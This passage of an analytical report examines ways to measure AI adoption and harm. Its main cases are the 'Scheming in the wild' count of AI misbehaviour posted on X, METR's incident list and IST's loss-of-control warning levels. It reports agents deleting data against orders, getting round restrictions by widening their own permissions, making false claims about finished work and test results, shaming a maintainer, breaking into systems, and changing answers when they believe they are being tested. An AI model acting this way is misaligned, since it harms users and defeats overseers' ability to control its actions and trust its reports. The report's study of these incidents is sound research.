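Outsiders can at least check some of the evidence. OpenAI names many of the websites and social media accounts, and the FBI had separately warned about one of the scams in the February report. Companies could make the reports much more useful for measurement by publishing the number of accounts they ban each quarter for each type of misuse, with fixed definitions. A rise in bans could still mean better detection, so they would also need to say when they changed their detection methods.

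## Screenshots of AI misbehaviour posted on X

AI agents can do harm without anyone misusing them, for example by deleting files that the user told them to keep. Users have no obvious place to report such incidents, and journalists rarely cover them unless the damage is serious, so some users post screenshots on X (formerly Twitter).

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses screenshots posted on X to count incidents of AI misbehaviour between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the British think tank where the three work, continues the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

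The researchers define *scheming* as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. They count a broader set of "scheming-related" incidents, in which an AI system acted against someone's wishes or concealed something, but not necessarily both. For example, they would count an agent that openly ignores an order to stop.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers began with a keyword search for posts that mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a shared chat. Each post also had to contain either a word associated with misbehaviour, such as "sabotage", or an expression of alarm, such as "yikes". The keywords included everyday words such as "plan" and "problem", so the search returned a huge number of irrelevant posts.

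| Step | Number left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search on X | 3,391,950 posts | |
| First AI filter | 183,420 posts | 5.4% |
| Score of at least 5 out of 9 from a second AI model | 895 posts | 0.5% |
| Removal of duplicates | 698 incidents | 78% |

A cheap language model first filtered the posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model from Anthropic, then read the text and images of each remaining post and scored it from 0 to 9.

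A post should score 0 if it includes no transcript, either as a screenshot or a shared chat. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that is less likely to be an ordinary mistake, although the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when unsure, and to mark down jokes, adverts and cases where the user had tricked the AI into misbehaving. They left out incidents from laboratory tests.

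The last step was to remove duplicates, because a popular story attracts many posts. For example, 112 of the 895 posts were about an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user was ordering it to stop. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. This can merge separate events, so the researchers checked every group of three or more posts, with help from Claude. They split up six reports of Claude deleting data, for example, because each described a different event.

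The checks missed some errors. The researchers also counted five posts about Replit, a coding tool, as five separate incidents, although by their own descriptions one post was a round-up of several products' failures and two were later reports of events already on the list. One of the events also appears to be the loss of a company's database that Fortune reported in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few such errors barely affect the total, but they show that the count is based on when posts appeared rather than when events happened.

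### What the AI systems did

Many of the incidents involved agents with access to a user's files, accounts or code. Some agents deleted data or published code after the user had forbidden it. Others got around restrictions, for example by giving themselves wider permissions or starting a second agent that had them. Agents also made many false claims about their work, such as saying they had saved files or fixed faults when they had not, and some made up test results. In a few cases an agent wrote a message approving its own plan and later attributed it to the user.

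Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In that incident, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular programming library, and a volunteer who maintains the library rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming the volunteer. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which contained no direction to do anything like this.

The misbehaviour is sometimes petty. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to get its own user a place. The agent apologised but could not put the stranger back on the list.

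According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, and none was catastrophic. The more serious cases included the permanent loss of personal files and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business.

The worst cases are hard to attribute to scheming. For example, a user asked an agent to clear a cache (a store of temporary files), and the agent wiped an entire drive. An agent that had misunderstood the request would have done the same damage.

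Some of the evidence of intent is also weak. In several incidents, the sign of deception is that the AI "admitted" to it when confronted. A language model may agree with an accusation because agreement is a likely reply, so a confession doesn't show why the model acted as it did. The researchers similarly warn that the reasoning a model writes out before it answers does not always match how it reached the answer.

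### The rise from October to March, and July's figures

Incidents grew much faster than online discussion of AI misbehaviour. There were 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

In a statistical model, the daily counts grew by about 47% a month. After the researchers adjusted for the number of posts on the subject and the number of negative posts about AI, growth was slower but still clear, at roughly 27% a month.

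*Signals in the Noise* (2026), one of the papers that have since relied on the result, examines how to detect loss of control from public sources. It treats the statistically significant rise in incidents as proof that the method can find scheming at scale. Statistical significance means only that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the extra incidents. It doesn't show whether AI systems behaved worse or people reported more.

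The observatory's later figures come from IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on CLTR's August update. Dividing each count by the number of days makes the periods comparable:

| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
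| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

Incidents nearly doubled in July, as news reports said, but most of the increase reversed an earlier fall. July's rate was about the same as in February and March. The rate over the 30 days to 7 August was a record, but only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. By 9 August the observatory had identified 1,664 incidents. If that total includes the study's 698, the average since mid-March was about 6.4 a day.

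The July rise could have several causes. Eastern Eye mentions reports that hundreds of AI agents had worked together to hack a software repository, and such news may lead people to watch their own agents more closely and post what they see. CLTR may also have updated its keywords or scoring model. To test the first explanation, CLTR would need to compare July's incidents with the number of posts on the subject that month, as the original study did for the winter.

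CLTR also says that a growing share of incidents are severe, because they involve more deception or a greater departure from the user's wishes. That could matter more than the total, but news reports of the update don't include a figure for this share.

### Could false alarms explain the count?

To check the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues picked 52 posts, some with clear examples of scheming-related behaviour and some with none, and had two experts score each one. They averaged the two scores, or asked the experts to discuss them if they differed by more than two points. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which MIT's team also used for ratings of AI incidents. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined scores at 0.77, the highest of nine models.

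As in MIT's test, a combined score is easier to match than a single expert's score. The researchers also chose the best of the nine models using the same 52 posts that produced its score, so luck may have raised that score.

The number of posts scored is a more serious problem. Nearly all of the 183,420 posts that reached Claude were irrelevant, so even a tiny false-positive rate (the share of irrelevant posts that it scored 5 or more) would produce many false incidents. A rate of 0.2% would produce about 367, or 41% of the 895 incidents. A rate of 0.49% would account for all of them.

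A test on 52 posts is too small to distinguish these rates from zero. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and the model had scored every one correctly, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 6%. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% would require the model to score about 1,500 irrelevant posts without a mistake.

The first filter could also have discarded posts about genuine incidents. If one in 10,000 of the 3.2 million posts it removed described a genuine incident, the study missed about 320.

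False positives cast more doubt on the total than on the rise. A constant false-positive rate of 0.2% would produce about 62 false incidents in the first month and 107 in the last, before removing any duplicates. Subtracting them would leave about 3 genuine incidents in the first month and 212 in the last, a much steeper rise than 4.9-fold.

False positives could explain the rise only if they had become more common, which is possible because more people were using agents by the end of the study. An agent deleting the wrong folder by mistake looks more like disobedience than a chatbot getting a date wrong does, so posts about ordinary mistakes may have become harder to filter out.

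The count also depends heavily on the cut-off score of 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5, so scoring every post one point lower would leave only 182. Kappa is a poor test of this cut-off because it penalises small disagreements lightly. A model that often gave a 5 where the experts gave a 4 could still have a high kappa, but each of those errors would add an incident to the count.

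The model didn't always follow its instructions either. It gave one post a score of at least 5, although the post had no transcript and should have scored 0. The researchers believe that case is authentic, so the mistake may have done no harm, but it shows that the prompt's rules don't guarantee which posts pass the filter.

Experts could settle much of this by reading all 895 posts, which would take about 30 hours at two minutes each. The researchers read only some of the posts, mostly the highest-scoring ones, which are the least likely to be false alarms. They published their full prompt and most of their search terms, so other researchers can repeat the exercise. Flashpoint's count of criminal posts can't be checked this way.

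### Incidents per unit of use

The number of incidents can rise because AI systems misbehave more often or because people use them more. The number of posts about AI misbehaviour reflects how much people discuss it, so comparing incidents with posts doesn't separate these two explanations.

People were using agents far more by the end of the study. Borri and colleagues report that agentic tokens on OpenRouter rose about ninefold from October to February. If incidents rose 4.9-fold while use rose ninefold, incidents per token fell by almost half. AI Focus's count of code on GitHub also suggests that use outpaced incidents, since Claude Code's share of public commits rose more than sixfold between September 2025 and March 2026.

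Tokens are a flawed denominator, however. Users care about the chance that an agent will misbehave during a task, and tokens per task were probably rising too. If the average task used more than about 1.8 times as many tokens in February as in October (9 ÷ 4.9), incidents per task rose.

That could happen without tasks becoming much longer, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. The example agent that read 145,000 tokens in a ten-step task would read 390,000 in a twenty-step one, or 2.7 times as many. OpenRouter's traffic also probably grew faster than agent use in general. The winter figures therefore can't show whether agents became more or less likely to misbehave.

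The figures for spring and summer are stronger evidence that the rate fell. Incidents per day were about the same in July as in February and March, but agentic tokens on OpenRouter more than tripled between February and May and kept growing until August, so incidents per token must have fallen by at least two thirds. The rate per task could have stayed level only if the average task used more than three times as many tokens as in February.

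A lower rate of posts doesn't necessarily mean a lower rate of misbehaviour. A user whose agent ignored an instruction in February may have been shocked enough to post about it, while one who saw the same thing in July may have restored the affected file from a backup without posting.

### The comparison with drug side effects

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't measure how prone models are to scheming, because it can't count the interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. They say the rise in reported incidents could reflect more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in what people report or a greater tendency to scheme. They also expect posts to miss many incidents, and recommend checking the posts against experiments and AI companies' records.

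The researchers defend their data by comparing them with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator. The regulator cannot verify every report but still learns from them. The researchers argue that their data are likewise good enough to suggest experiments, follow trends and identify sudden spikes worth investigating.

The comparison works well for discovering new problems. If several patients report the same unusual rash after taking a new drug, the regulator has reason to investigate, even without knowing how many people took it. Similarly, a few well-documented posts can show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. The researchers found real-world cases of several behaviours previously seen mainly in experiments, such as deceiving a user to reach a goal. They also found a less familiar one, in which a model mistook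 a real conversation for a test and changed its answers to suit.

Screenshots posted on X are less useful for tracking trends. A medicines regulator can compare the number of side-effect reports for a drug with an estimate of how often doctors prescribe it, but only the companies that run AI agents know how many tasks the agents carry out. If those companies published monthly task totals, researchers could calculate a rate from the observatory's count, although changes in people's willingness to post would still distort the rate.

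A drug regulator can also ask the person who sent a report what else they were taking. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked into the background of some incidents but did not routinely contact the people who had posted them, though they suggest doing so where the stakes justify it. Contacting posters would help most with screenshots, which anyone can fake. Links to shared chats are more reliable because the AI company hosts the conversation and the user can't alter it.

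### Who posts, and what they miss

X's users include many technology professionals, and Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the cases in 2026. The count is therefore weak evidence of how AI behaves in hospitals, schools or government offices. Even among developers, many can't post screenshots because their employers' code is confidential.

Users can also post only the incidents they notice. If an agent lies about its work and the user never finds out, the lie isn't counted, so the count mostly covers deceptions that failed. If AI systems became better at concealing what they do, the count could fall while the problem got worse. The researchers treat minor incidents as possible early warnings of serious ones, much as airlines use reports of near misses, but this works only while users can still spot the minor ones.

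Databases built on news stories miss even more of these cases. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found. The OECD's automated monitor recorded the observatory's July total as a single incident. The explanation in the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) refers to injury to people through cyberattacks, although CLTR said most of the incidents had caused no major harm.

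AI companies and outside testers can see cases that never reach social media. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and took 24 from company publications, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Twenty-one of the 24 published cases came from Anthropic's reports on its models, which may mean only that Anthropic publishes more than its competitors.

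The list does not measure a trend, but its evidence on each case is far better than a typical screenshot. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its authority and concealed something, and in five of those it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. A user fooled this way would not have posted about it on X. None of the agents disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so routine checks by the companies could have caught all 44. METR warns that companies may have failed to notice or disclose much more severe incidents.

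## How well the sources work as early warning

METR's list of agent incidents, like most collections of cases, explains failures after they happen. Early warning requires a leading indicator whose figures come out quickly.

| Source | What it counts | Who is missing | Who decides that AI is involved | Delay | Has it moved before a confirmed outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | Adverts that mention AI | Firms that retrain their own staff | The employer, then a keyword list | Days to weeks | No. The share rose only from mid-2023, after ChatGPT's release |
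| Hiring and payroll records | Jobs advertised, people employed | Firms that aren't the data company's clients | Economists, mostly using exposure scores | Weeks to months | Unclear. Young workers' jobs declined, but economists dispute the cause |
| Freelance marketplaces | Job posts, contracts, earnings | Work agreed off the platform | Economists, by comparing types of work | Months to years | Partly. Demand fell before young employees' jobs did |
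| Web visits and app downloads | Estimated visits and installations | API customers, people who run their own models | The analyst who lists the AI products | Days to weeks | Partly. DeepSeek's surge came before lasting use |
| Token traffic and prices | Tokens used, price per token | About 98% of the world's tokens | No one needs to | None for prices, weeks for traffic | No. Tokens rose fourteenfold while the share of workers using AI stayed level |
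| AI companies' usage records | Samples of chats, sorted by task | Other companies' users | No one needs to | Months | Not tested |
| Published text and code | Typical AI wording, AI labels | Private documents, unlabelled code | A statistical model, or whoever adds the label | A day for code, months for papers | Not tested |
| Fraud complaints and hotlines | Reports that mention or involve AI | Victims who don't report | The victim, a company or an analyst | Months to over a year | No |
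| Incident databases, criminal forums, threat reports | News events, posts, banned accounts | Harm that no one looks for | Editors, software or investigators | Days to months | No |
| Screenshots on X | Posts that show AI misbehaviour | Users who don't post or don't notice | The user, then a language model | Weeks | Perhaps, for the type of behaviour |

The best example of early warning in this field is the Census Bureau's question about whether firms expect to use AI. It isn't in the table because it comes from an official survey.

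Posts on X may have given early warning of agents getting around restrictions. Users posted examples from October 2025, and in July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The posts showed that agents sometimes behaved this way, but not when a serious case would happen or which company it would involve.

### What the sources share and where they differ

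None of the sources has the denominator that a warning would need, which for harm would be the number of times people used AI.

An incident count is much more useful when a company also discloses how many cases it checked. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500. The rate applies only to tests, some of which had live internet access by mistake, but a later review could show whether it had risen.

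The sources' definitions change, as when Upwork began to count work by "AI-skilled talent". Private companies own most of the data and can change the definitions at any time.

How well a source works as early warning depends mainly on whether it tracks adoption or harm. Adoption sources are mostly fast and broad, and several don't require anyone to recognise that AI was involved. For example, every visit to ChatGPT is a visit to an AI product. Harm sources usually depend on someone recognising it, so their counts may rise most steeply after a type of misuse has been publicised, when a warning is no longer useful.

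### What a fair test requires

Suppose a labour ministry wants to use freelance job posts to warn of job losses. It first publishes a rule: if posts for one type of work fall 20% relative to the rest within six months, employment in matching occupations will fall at least 5% relative to others within two years. The ministry then applies the rule to every type of work, checks the results against payroll records, and counts both failed and successful predictions.

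No one has published a test like this for any of the ten sources. Researchers usually start from a known event, such as the release of ChatGPT, and look back for changes in the data. That is a reasonable way to study causes, but it is too easy as a test of early warning because it leaves out the times when the data changed and nothing followed.

Under such a rule, freelance data would have given a correct warning for young employees, if AI did cause their losses, and a false alarm for experienced ones.

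Borri and colleagues came closer to a fair test in their study of Claude Code 2.0, because they fixed each company's exposure before the release. However, they chose that release with hindsight, and one event can't show how often the method gives false alarms.

A warning should also predict better than a simple alternative, such as assuming that last month's trend will continue, because otherwise the extra data add nothing.

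The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports forecasts that senior executives in seven countries gave between May and July 2026. On balance, 4% of firms expect to start using AI within three years, and firms in most of the countries expect their use of generative AI to fall. Anyone can check both forecasts in 2029, and researchers could publish rival forecasts now from job adverts or token traffic.

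### Why many indicators mean many false alarms

Suppose an agency watches 20 independent indicators, and each has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm in any week. The chance that none gives a false alarm in a given week is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the agency would get at least one in about 64% of weeks, or 33 weeks a year. If one real problem arose that year and the agency detected it, only about one in 34 of the weeks with an alarm would involve a real problem.

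The agency could respond only when several indicators give an alarm in the same week:

| Indicators needed in the same week | Weeks with a false alarm | Number per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 33 |
| 2 | 26% | 14 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 4 |
| 4 | 1.6% | Fewer than 1 |

It could also make each indicator stricter. If each had a 0.25% chance of a false alarm each week, at least one would give a false alarm in about 5% of weeks. Both approaches make it easier to miss a real problem that starts small or shows up in only one place.

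Twenty indicators is a modest number, since one source can supply dozens. For example, Indeed Hiring Lab tracks AI mentions in 48 occupations. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm every week, there would be at least one false alarm in 91% of weeks.

These calculations assume that the indicators are independent, but many are not. News of a serious hack can produce more posts on X, more entries in incident databases and more talk on criminal forums in the same week. If all 20 indicators always moved together, false alarms would occur in only 5% of weeks, but all 20 would occur at once. Waiting for four to agree would then leave the rate at 5% instead of cutting it to 1.6%. Agreement between payroll records and web traffic is therefore better evidence than agreement between two sources that both follow the news.

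### Google Flu Trends

Public health has already tried using private data for early warning, and official figures were available to check the results. In 2008 Google began using how often people searched for 45 phrases to estimate how many Americans had flu-like illness. The official figures came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects reports on patients from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers and publishes them six days after each week ends. Google's estimates had no such delay, so they always covered at least one more week (Kandula and Shaman, 2019, *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*).

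Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In the winter of 2012–13, it greatly overestimated the amount of flu and put the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. At one point that winter, its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

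Google had chosen its search phrases from about 50 million candidates by how well they matched past flu figures. With so many candidates, some will match by chance, and others will match because they also peak in winter, like the searches about high-school basketball that the developers had to remove. A model built this way partly measures the season, which may be why it missed a pandemic that began in spring.

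The overestimates probably had other causes. Google had changed its search engine to suggest related searches and, later, to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu searches without an increase in illness. News coverage of a bad flu season may also have led healthy people to search, but it can't explain two years of overestimates.

The AI sources have similar problems. Indeed's keywords pick up recruitment disclosures, and Fiverr's visitor numbers depend on how Google presents its results.

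Kandula and Shaman argue that Google Flu Trends was more useful than its reputation suggests. The CDC's first figures for each week are incomplete because some providers report late, so they compared both Google's estimates and the CDC's first figures with the final figures. Google's average squared error was 33 times that of the CDC's first figures in 2012–13, and about 2.5 times when that season is left out.

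A 2019 study corrected Google's flu estimates with a model that used Google's and the CDC's figures from the previous three weeks. The correction cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, which made Google's estimates more accurate than the CDC's first figures. Forecasts for one to four weeks ahead also improved in all but two regions when they included the corrected estimates. Google had ended the service in 2015.

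The correction worked because there were frequent official figures to correct against. The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey could provide such figures for AI adoption by firms, but it has only about two dozen readings between its wording changes in November 2025 and October 2026. No official series exists for misuse, so if AI-labelled fraud complaints doubled next year, researchers would have nothing like the CDC's figures to check them against.

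### Warning levels for loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They used it to design a formal warning system for one of the most serious AI risks, loss of control, which they define as a state in which an AI system strays so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent or undo the results.

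Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if it happened, while an *indication* is documented evidence that it has happened. The indications determine the warning level:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
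| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several similar incidents in real use, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has failed and harm is occurring on a large scale |

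In August 2026, IST applied the levels to several incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in and a case from the UK AI Security Institute's tests. In the British case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. IST found three indicators in this case: acquiring resources without permission, deception and manipulation. It rated the incidents at Level 2.

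That rating looks too low by IST's own criteria. Two or more indicators in the same system is a criterion for Level 3, and three in one case is a criterion for Level 4. Level 4 may also require widespread incidents and measurable harm, and the British institute reported no harm. IST may have had good reasons for its rating, but a warning system should settle how to apply its criteria before an incident happens.

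The February report says that all seven indicators had already appeared in real use as well as in research, which would have been enough for Level 2. It took no formal position on the level at the time. The August rating was therefore no higher than the February evidence already supported, although IST considered the new incidents serious enough to need sustained attention. Terms such as "isolated" and "widespread" are not defined numerically, so two analysts could easily choose different levels.

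Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the levels are meant to help policymakers see when to pause, reassess and intervene before the risk grows. The main difference between Levels 3 and 4 is whether people can still reverse the problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 a system may already be in wide use, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. Useful warnings would therefore have to come at Levels 2 and 3, where the criteria are hardest to apply.

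It's also unclear who should act on a warning. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that a California law and an EU code of practice both mention loss of control, but that decision-makers have no shared understanding of what the term means. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* argues that loss-of-control risks are increasingly plausible and that no one has addressed them.

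After the Hugging Face break-in, a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. Both acted after the companies disclosed the break-in, not because a warning level had changed.

### Incident investigation in Britain and Europe

The AI Security Institute funds the observatory that counts screenshots on X. It has also given Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham a grant to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. Such investigations could supply the background that screenshots lack.

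Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

These deadlines are much shorter than the FBI's annual cycle, but they start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so someone still has to recognise that AI may have been involved. The rules also cover only certain uses of AI, and usually wouldn't cover a fraudster's use of an ordinary chatbot. The main advantage of these reports is that the company may know how often customers use its system. Regulators that asked for that figure with every report could calculate an incident rate.

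### The US AI Workforce Hub

The Trump administration has chosen to collect private data on a large scale. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Labor to lead research into how AI affects workers. The department's page *AI Workforce Hub* says that the hub will combine public and private data on jobs, skills, AI adoption and productivity.

The page lists 41 founding partners, several of which own sources in the table. Lightcast, Indeed and LinkedIn have job adverts, Ramp has card payments, and OpenAI and Microsoft have records of how people use AI. ADP, Anthropic, OpenRouter and Upwork are not on the list, so the hub may lack the payroll records and token data behind some of the best-known findings.

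Private data may come out quickly, but agreements to share them take time, and the project has taken longer than planned. In November 2025 the Department of Labor's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* (2025) gave January 2026 as the launch date. In late April the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, was still promising a launch in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026).

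Stockton also said that private companies have leading indicators of economic changes in their data. The hub would be a good place to test that claim. It could publish forecasts from each partner's data and, once the official figures were out, report how often each source's forecasts were wrong.

The government's own view of AI could also affect the results. Keith Sonderling, the acting labour secretary, told Axios that "the government does not have the data" (*Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026). He also expects AI to help workers more than it replaces them. The companies that supply data on AI use also profit from that view, so the hub will be more credible if independent economists can repeat its calculations. Sonderling has promised to publish the findings.

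### Which decisions a warning could justify

A warning that is usually wrong can still be useful if responding to it takes little effort and does little harm. If only one alarm in 34 is genuine, a response is worth making when its benefit in the genuine case is more than 34 times the burden of responding. A few days of reading complaints could easily meet that threshold, while a ban on a popular product probably wouldn't.

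| Warning | Who could act | What it could justify | What it couldn't justify alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump in AI-labelled fraud complaints | The FBI and banks | Checking a sample of the evidence, warning customers | A claim that AI fraud has risen by the same amount |
| A fall in freelance posts for one type of work | A labour ministry | New survey questions for that occupation | Closing training courses |
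| A jump in reports that one agent deletes files | The company that makes it | A search of its logs for similar cases | A claim that the agent has become less safe |
| A fall in nudify apps in store search results | App stores and regulators | Searches for renamed apps and websites | Ending enforcement |

An early warning is easier to use when it identifies something specific. The Tech Transparency Project's list of nudify apps gave Apple and Google particular apps to remove, which a download total could not have done.

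Warnings about jobs are harder to act on. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates for the whole economy and can't use them to help only junior programmers. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, has still set up a task force to look for faster data, according to Axios. That makes sense, because the Fed needs to know early if overall employment is falling, whatever the cause.

### When companies withdraw data or game a measure

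Goldschlag warns that a company may stop publishing statistics at any time if they are no longer profitable. Google did not explain why it ended Google Flu Trends, but it left the past estimates online, so researchers could study what had gone wrong. An AI company could withdraw its usage data when the figures became embarrassing, leaving a gap in the record.

Contracts could reduce this risk. A government that relies on a private data series could require the provider to keep its definition fixed, give several months' notice before ending the series, and supply a copy of the past data. It could also pay the provider to run the old and new methods side by side whenever the method changes, so that analysts have both figures for the same months.

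Companies can also change their behaviour to improve a published measure. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). This would produce more consistent records than press releases, but an employer that feared bad publicity could make several small layoffs instead of one mass layoff, or conclude that AI was not a factor.

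Ranking AI companies by reported incidents would create worse incentives. Most of the published cases on METR's list come from Anthropic, so such a ranking would punish a company for publishing more than its competitors do. IST asks whether the summer's incidents involved only OpenAI and Anthropic by coincidence or because both companies' models had reached a new level of ability. Other companies may instead have had similar incidents that they didn't find or disclose.

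Measures that are hard to manipulate are safer to rely on. A developer can delete an AI label from code in seconds, but a firm is unlikely to change its payroll to mislead economists.

### Better official surveys, and the reply that they are too slow

Goldschlag's main answer to these problems is to improve official statistics. Several of his eleven recommendations would add AI to surveys that already exist:

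- The Census Bureau would ask about AI every year in its large Annual Business Survey.
- The monthly survey of job openings would ask firms whether they use AI, and perhaps how many people they hired or lost because of it.
- The Current Population Survey would ask workers about AI, as academic surveys already do.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* similarly proposes three questions a month in the Current Population Survey. A Senate bill described by Senator Kelly's office (2026) would require the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey to include questions on AI adoption and its effects on workers every quarter for ten years. A long series would be valuable only if the questions' wording stays the same.

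Goldschlag also proposed linking firms' survey answers to official employment records, so that economists could compare hiring at firms that do and don't use AI instead of guessing from share prices or exposure scores. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, made the same proposal to the Senate subcommittee. Denmark's linked records are an example of this approach.

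The usual objection to official statistics is that they take too long. The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to ask people about AI in a survey where they record how they spend a whole day, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). This would link AI use to specific activities, which no other federal survey does. But the questions still need approval and would start in January 2027, so a full year of answers won't exist until 2028.

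The objection is weaker for the fortnightly Census survey and for some official records. American employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and states pass the records to a national directory at least twice a month. Goldschlag proposes combining that directory with other employment records and adding people's occupations, which could show a fall in hiring of young programmers without depending on one payroll company's clients. He says this is feasible, though he admits that linking such records is difficult.

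Fast official figures also have errors. *Federal Statistics* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit of the monthly US jobs report, gives July 2023 as an example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported 187,000 new jobs for that month, then revised the figure to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally 148,000. In 2024, the first estimate for a month typically used replies from about 60% of the sample, and the third used about 90%.

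The July 2023 revisions show why official data are useful for checking other sources. The bureau publishes every revision and eventually compares its estimates with unemployment insurance records covering about 97% of American jobs. Similarweb and Flashpoint publish no comparable check of their figures.

Improving official surveys would also take money and independence, and both are uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics budgeted for 2,019 full-time posts in 2025 and has requested 1,754 for 2027. The request would also cut its funding by $40.5 million, or nearly 6%, from the 2026 level. GAO found that response rates to the jobs surveys have fallen, and that in 2025 the government abolished three committees that advised on its statistics. That summer President Trump fired the head of the bureau, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data.

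Official surveys are the better long-term investment for measuring adoption and jobs, and the main questions there are what to ask and how to link the answers. They are less useful for tracking misuse. A survey could ask a random sample of people whether they had lost money to fraud, which would provide the denominator needed to calculate a fraud rate, but it would miss any use of AI that victims didn't recognise.
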